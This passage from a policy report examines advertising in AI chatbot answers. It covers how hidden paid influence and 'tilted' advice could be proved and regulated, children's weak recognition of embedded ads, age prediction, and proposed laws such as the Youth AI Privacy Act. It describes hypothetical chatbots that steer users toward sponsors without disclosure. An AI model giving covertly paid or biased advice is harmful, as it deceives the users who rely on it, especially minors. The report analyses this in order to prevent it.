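Rules that depend on payment may not cover self-preferencing, because no outsider has paid for the recommendation. General deception law could still require the provider to reveal its interest. The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest companies, called "gatekeepers", from favouring their own products in rankings. OpenAI is not a gatekeeper, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think its designation as a search engine makes it more likely to become one.

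An ad in a chatbot's answer can be hard to label when it is only part of a sentence. The FTC saw this difficulty in the 1960s, when it considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants in the style of a feature article. It suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" next to the column, but warned that some ads copy the format of an article so exactly that the word would become meaningless.

A provider could highlight Brand A's name in the paid mention, but this might suggest that the reasons given for choosing the shoe were independent. It could mark the whole answer as advertising, but then the reader might ignore sound advice about injuries. The tilted answer would need a sentence such as "A maker of cushioned shoes paid to influence this answer", because the label "Ad" alone would not show the runner which way the advice is biased. Providers would be reluctant to print such a sentence,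 so a strict labelling rule might work mainly by discouraging them from selling this kind of influence.

**How to prove influence.** A regulator can prove deception with less evidence than a scientist would need to prove influence. The FTC needs to show that a hidden payment is likely to affect people's choices, not that it changed a particular runner's mind. Regulators don't need to show even a likely effect for the EU's listed practices. A contract with Brand A and an unlabelled recommendation could therefore be enough, without thousands of test answers. A runner who sued for damages would usually have to show a personal loss, which is much harder.

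The e-book experiment gives providers a serious defence. Labels barely changed what people chose, so a provider could argue that hiding the payment made no difference. But the participants may not have connected the labels with the advice. The FTC also counts it as an effect if people trust a claim more because they don't recognise it as advertising. The defence would be strongest in an EU case about the tilted answer, because an authority there has to show a likely effect on decisions.

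Regulators can demand contracts, prompts and internal messages, but someone first has to suspect that an answer is biased, and a biased answer gives users very little to complain about.

### Proposed remedies

NYU Stern proposes strictly separating the teams that optimise ads from the teams that train the model to serve its users. In 2003, American regulators similarly made ten large Wall Street firms separate their share analysts from their investment bankers, to stop analysts from recommending shares in order to win business for the bank.

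Such a rule would go further than the separation OpenAI describes, because it could also cover decisions about training. But the same executives would still run both teams and see the revenue, so they could choose the more profitable version of a model even if the teams never communicated. The rule would also be hard to apply to a shop's assistant, which is meant to both advise and sell.

**A duty of loyalty.** The law could require a chatbot's provider to put the user's interests first, as lawyers must with their clients. Legal 500 describes the Digital Fairness Act's rule on conflicted agents as a duty of this kind, although the rule only requires disclosure and confirmation. A full duty would prohibit the provider from recommending a more expensive flight to earn a commission, even if the user clicked "OK". It would also cover tilted answers, whether or not they name a brand.

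The main objection is vagueness. A runner's interests might include price, comfort, quick delivery and working conditions in the factory, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot weighed them honestly. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to similar proposals for social media companies in 2019, arguing that a company that earns its money from advertising can't easily be loyal to its users while its directors also owe duties to shareholders.

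A ban on conflicted advice from chatbots could improve their answers but make them less affordable, as Britain's experience with financial advice suggests. At the end of 2012, Britain banned commissions on most retail investment advice, which removed a reason to recommend expensive products. Advisers then charged their clients directly, and regulators later worried about an "advice gap" for people with small savings. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot provider can still fund free answers with separate ads.

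**Independent audits.** NYU Stern also calls for regular audits of AI advertising systems, and the DSA will require audits of ChatGPT. Users rarely suspect hidden advertising, so it helps that audits don't depend on complaints. But audits are expensive, and small companies might struggle to pay for them. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor also has some influence over how thorough the audit is.

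The simplest proposal from NYU Stern is to ban paid influence over chatbots' answers. Ads shown separately from the answers could continue, so providers would keep the advertising income they have now. The best argument for a ban is that labels have only a weak effect, which suggests that disclosure alone won't protect people.

Defining the ban would be difficult. A ban on every paid influence might stop an airline's assistant from recommending the airline's own flights, or a chatbot from citing a review site that earns commissions. But if the ban covered only named products, sponsors could pay to influence how answers frame a topic instead. In the United States, a ban would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test, the government may restrict truthful advertising for legal products only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest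 and isn't broader than necessary. A provider would argue that requiring labels is narrower than a ban. The government could cite the e-book experiment, though a single study of low-priced novels may not convince a court.

Technology companies tend to favour relying on existing law. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that EU law already addresses the harms the Act is meant to prevent. They have a strong case on the paid mention, which is already illegal on both sides of the Atlantic and which no large service has disclosed selling. New rules could impose costs on every provider to prevent something none is known to do. General rules also adapt better than specific ones, as the FTC showed when it extended them from newspaper columns to search results.

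The case is much weaker for the tilted answer. Existing law probably prohibits it, but an authority would first have to discover it, then find a payment and connect that payment to advice that looks ordinary. After a first offence in the United States, the company may have to do little more than promise to stop. Higher fines alone would not fix this, because a provider that never expects to be caught has little reason to fear them. Requiring providers to record every commercial input to an answer would help more. Investigators could then trace the advice about cushioning to Brand A's payment, although providers would have to keep these records separate from what the runner had said about an injured knee.

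## Advertising to children and teenagers

Few adults in the e-book experiment noticed that a chatbot was promoting a book, and children have less practice at spotting a sales pitch. Research on how children understand advertising mostly covers television, games and online video, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether they recognise an ad in a chatbot's answer.

### When children recognise an ad

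By age 5, almost all children can tell a television commercial from the programme around it, according to the FTC staff paper *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* (2023). The voice-over and the call to buy something help them recognise the commercial. An ad inside the content usually lacks these cues, and children between 3 and 7 find it much harder to recognise. Many children under 7 also struggle to imagine what other people are thinking, so they may not understand that somebody wants to persuade them.

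Older children still miss many ads. In one study that the FTC's staff cite, fewer than half of children aged 5 to 11 could tell that an influencer's ad or an "unboxing" video (in which someone unpacks a product on camera) was advertising. More could tell when the video had prominent cues such as a disclosure or a skip button, though a promotion in a chatbot's answer has no skip button.

*Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 articles on people aged 6 to 17, including several on games built around a brand. In South Korea, 556 children aged 7 to 11 saw pictures of a game that promoted a coffee chain, and the younger ones were less likely to recognise it as advertising. In Portugal, 231 children aged 7 and 8 played a game featuring either snacks, such as ice cream and crisps, or healthy foods, such as fruit. Those who played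 the snack game liked the snacks more.

Children may recognise an ad without understanding its purpose. When 594 Australian children aged 4 to 12 watched a McDonald's commercial, only 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds understood that it was trying to change what they thought or did. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, children watched a sponsored video featuring fish sticks and answered questions on a scale from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly). Their answers averaged 4.11 on whether the video contained advertising, close to "yes, maybe", but only 3.08 on whether its makers wanted people to buy the fish sticks, close to "no, maybe".

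Teenagers recognise advertising better than younger children do, but not reliably. The FTC's staff describe a small study in which 12- to 14-year-olds said they knew about advertising on social media but didn't always recognise it when they saw it. In another study of the same age group, a notice saying that an influencer had been paid to promote a product worked better when it added that this was "to make you like" it. A label on a chatbot's recommendation might therefore help teenagers more if it explained what the sponsor wanted.

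Understanding an ad may not protect a young person from its influence. Packer and colleagues combined nine studies and found that ads for unhealthy products, such as junk food and e-cigarettes, made young people like the product or brand more, and that greater understanding did not reduce this effect. The review measured attitudes rather than purchases, and it had too little data to combine results on how the effect changes with age. In one American study of 3,665 teenagers aged 13 to 17, those who watched e-cigarette commercials had a more favourable view of e-cigarettes afterwards than those who watched none.

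*It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* describes the "food marketing defence model", which offers one explanation. To resist an ad, a child has to notice it, understand its purpose, be able to resist it and want to resist it. A label helps with the first two at most. The labels in the e-book experiment barely changed what adults chose either, so the problem isn't limited to children and teenagers.

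### Confiding in a chatbot

The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, states in its findings that about two-thirds of American teenagers used chatbots in 2025 and about a quarter used them daily. A third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

The FTC's staff warn that children who think of an animated character as a friend may be less critical of what it promotes. *Determinants of rural middle school students' adoption of AI chatbots* says that adolescents who feel a chatbot understands them are more likely to share private thoughts with it. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a companion character that classmates make fun of their acne. That disclosure could help sell the teenager a skin cream through the same character they turned to for comfort. It is unknown whether teenagers' or adults' trust in a character would extend to a product it promotes.

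The talking doll My Friend Cayla raised the same problem before large language models existed. In 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council found that the doll had ready-made phrases about how much it liked various Disney films, and that the company behind its app had a commercial relationship with Disney. Today's toys that use language models can fit such remarks to whatever the child has just said.

### What providers do

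OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the prediction uses signals such as the topics users discuss, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed these users in a version called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says this version should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, which would also make it less effective at selling products. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says that ads are "not currently" shown to teenagers on any plan, so the company hasn't ruled out showing them in the future.

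The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that OpenAI's age-prediction system at times judged about 12% of minors to be adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. The report concerned access to sexual content, but the same system helps decide who sees ads. OpenAI may have improved it since.

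The exclusion also covers only people with accounts. People can use ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI says that ads in the logged-out version are "appropriate for all audiences". The Keyword reported two ads in one logged-out conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. A 12-year-old who uses ChatGPT on a family computer without logging in can therefore see ads even if the age prediction makes no mistakes.

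Google and Meta show ads to teenagers but restrict how advertisers can target them. In 2021 Google announced that it would stop companies from targeting ads by the age, gender or interests of people under 18. Since 2023 Meta has let advertisers target teenagers only by age and location, which should rule out targeting based on their chats with Meta AI. In January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters. Character.AI, a companion service, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, mainly because of safety concerns. Toy makers have no common public rule on what a talking toy may promote.

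### What a 12% error rate means

Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot on ad-supported accounts, and all of them claim to be adults. A system that mistakes 12% of them for adults would show ads to 120,000. The same rate applied to all 100 million young ChatGPT users would give 12 million, but the true number who see ads must be lower because some have given their real age, and others pay for ad-free plans or live in countries without ads.

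A provider can identify more teenagers by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it will then misclassify more adults. Suppose the chatbot also has ten million adult users, and its system mistakes 1% of them, or 100,000 people, for teenagers. A stricter cutoff might halve the number of teenagers who see ads to 60,000 but triple the number of misclassified adults to 300,000. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have already been placed in ChatGPT's teenage version and worry about the risk to their privacy if they prove their age to leave it. They may have to give Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or a government ID. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI doesn't receive them.

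### What the law covers

Rules to protect children mostly restrict using children's data to choose ads. A chatbot can choose an ad without a stored profile, because the current conversation shows what the user wants.

| Rule | Ages protected | Ads based on a profile | Ads based only on the current chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: COPPA | Under 13 | Need a parent's consent | Generally allowed |
| US: COPPA 2.0 (bill) | Under 17 | Banned | Generally allowed |
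| EU: Digital Services Act | Under 18 | Banned on platforms | Allowed |
| UK: Children's Code | Under 18 | Off by default | Allowed |
| US: Youth AI Privacy Act (bill) | Under 18 | Banned in chatbots | Banned in chatbots |

**The United States.** The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate consent to share a child's data with other companies, unless the service can't work without sharing it. This makes it harder to sell data for targeted ads, but a children's service may still show ads. COPPA covers only services that are directed at children or whose operators actually know a user is under 13. The FTC's staff think many younger children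 still get targeted ads as a result.

COPPA 2.0 would extend protection to teenagers up to 16 and ban ads individually targeted at them. By July 2026 the Senate and the House had passed different versions, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights*, so the bill had not become law.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, but the law doesn't restrict advertising. Maryland bans targeted ads to people a company knows, or should know, are under 18. But state privacy laws like Maryland's usually don't count ads as "targeted" if they are based on a person's current request or on activity within the company's own service, and ChatGPT's ads use both.

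In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they run companion chatbots. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, the agency asked about safety tests, age limits, personal information and how the companies make money from users' engagement. The inquiry gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show whether any company earns more when lonely teenagers keep talking, which outsiders can't find out from the chats.

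**The European Union and the United Kingdom.** Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. Like the Act's rule on ad labels, the ban apparently doesn't apply to ChatGPT, though OpenAI will have to consider minors in its risk assessment. Platforms also don't have to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, which means that not everyone has to prove their age but more children are left unprotected.

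An older European law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, may be more useful against chatbot advertising. It bans advertising that directly urges children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it. A chatbot that said "Ask your dad to get you these trainers" would break this rule, whether or not the company had a profile of the child. Saying "These are what the fast kids wear" might not break it, though it could easily lead the child to ask a parent for the trainers.

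British law contains the same ban. Under the UK's Children's Code, which applies data protection law to services that children are likely to use, profiling should be off by default. Under the advertising industry's guidance, marketing to under-12s that is closely woven into entertainment should also carry more prominent disclosure. Since January 2026 the UK has banned most paid online ads for unhealthy food and drink, whatever the viewer's age, so the rule also protects children who are logged out and whose age the provider doesn't know.

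### Senator Markey's letters and bill

On 22 January, Senator Markey wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI, asking them to commit to showing no ads or paid recommendations to children and teenagers in their chatbots (Senator Markey's office, 2026). OpenAI had already announced that it would exclude them, so he instead asked it to promise not to use their data for commercial profiling. He asked all seven companies whether any advertising deal would influence how they train their chatbots. He also pointed out that an ad-free conversation about a crisis could still affect which ads a person sees later.

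The replies were due by 12 February, but none appear to have been published. That month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of ads, which answers part of the letter.

Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would turn the request into law. A company that knows a user is under 18 could not set up its chatbot to advertise to that user, or have it recommend a product if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation. The second ban would cover sponsor instructions and shop commissions. The bill's definition of a chatbot includes ones that speak, so it would probably cover conversational toys. But the bill doesn't define advertising, so it may not cover an answer, paid for by Brand A, that stresses cushioning to a 15-year-old runner without naming the brand's shoe.

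The bill would also limit how chatbots could gradually shape minors' preferences. A chatbot could normally use a minor's personal data only within a session, which would end after 12 hours without a message or after three days at most. A parent could extend this to 30 days. A companion chatbot therefore couldn't remember that a child likes Brand A and build on that preference for a year. The FTC could seek fines for a first violation, which it usually can't do under general deception law, and state attorneys general could sue.

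The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Senator Markey's bill on 5 August 2026, his office announced in *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House to become law. The committee had removed a provision that would have let individuals sue, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill. Families would therefore depend on a regulator to act for them.

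### The costs of a full ban

A ban on ads to minors would cost OpenAI little. At the rates worked out earlier, ChatGPT's ads earn between $1.67 and $2.50 a year per weekly user. At that average, 100 million young people would bring in $167 million to $250 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's revenue. Teenagers could bring in more than the average because few of them probably pay for ad-free plans, or less because they have little money to spend. OpenAI already serves them without ads, so it evidently considers the cost acceptable.

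Under an advertising ban, a small companion app with mostly young users could lose most of its income. It might then close or charge a subscription that poorer families can't afford. Ji and colleagues make a similar argument for a cap instead of a ban, but they assume that users know how much ads degrade each plan, which is least plausible for children.

How much privacy users lose depends on how companies identify minors. The Youth AI Privacy Act doesn't require age checks, but it counts "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" as knowing that a user is a minor. A provider that ignored daily questions about ninth-grade homework could therefore be liable. The safest response for providers is to estimate everyone's age, which means analysing adults' conversations as well. Asking everyone for an ID would be more accurate, but it would exclude adults who have no ID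 or don't want to link one to their private questions.

For advertising alone, though, ID checks seem unnecessary. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager has good reason to object, because the teenage version restricts some content. If the mistake affected only ads, the adult would see fewer of them. A provider could therefore use a stricter cutoff for ads than for content and show no ads to users whose age is in doubt. In the illustration, the stricter cutoff keeps ads from 60,000 more teenagers, but also from 200,000 more adults. At $2.50 per adult, the provider loses $500,000 a year, or about $8 for each additional teenager who sees no ads.

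Providers and lawmakers could close two of the remaining gaps without estimating anyone's age. A provider could keep the logged-out version free of ads, though it would lose some revenue from adults. Lawmakers could ban companion characters from promoting products to anyone. That would restrict adults who don't mind a sales pitch from a character they like, but it would protect a 14-year-old who had entered a false date of birth.
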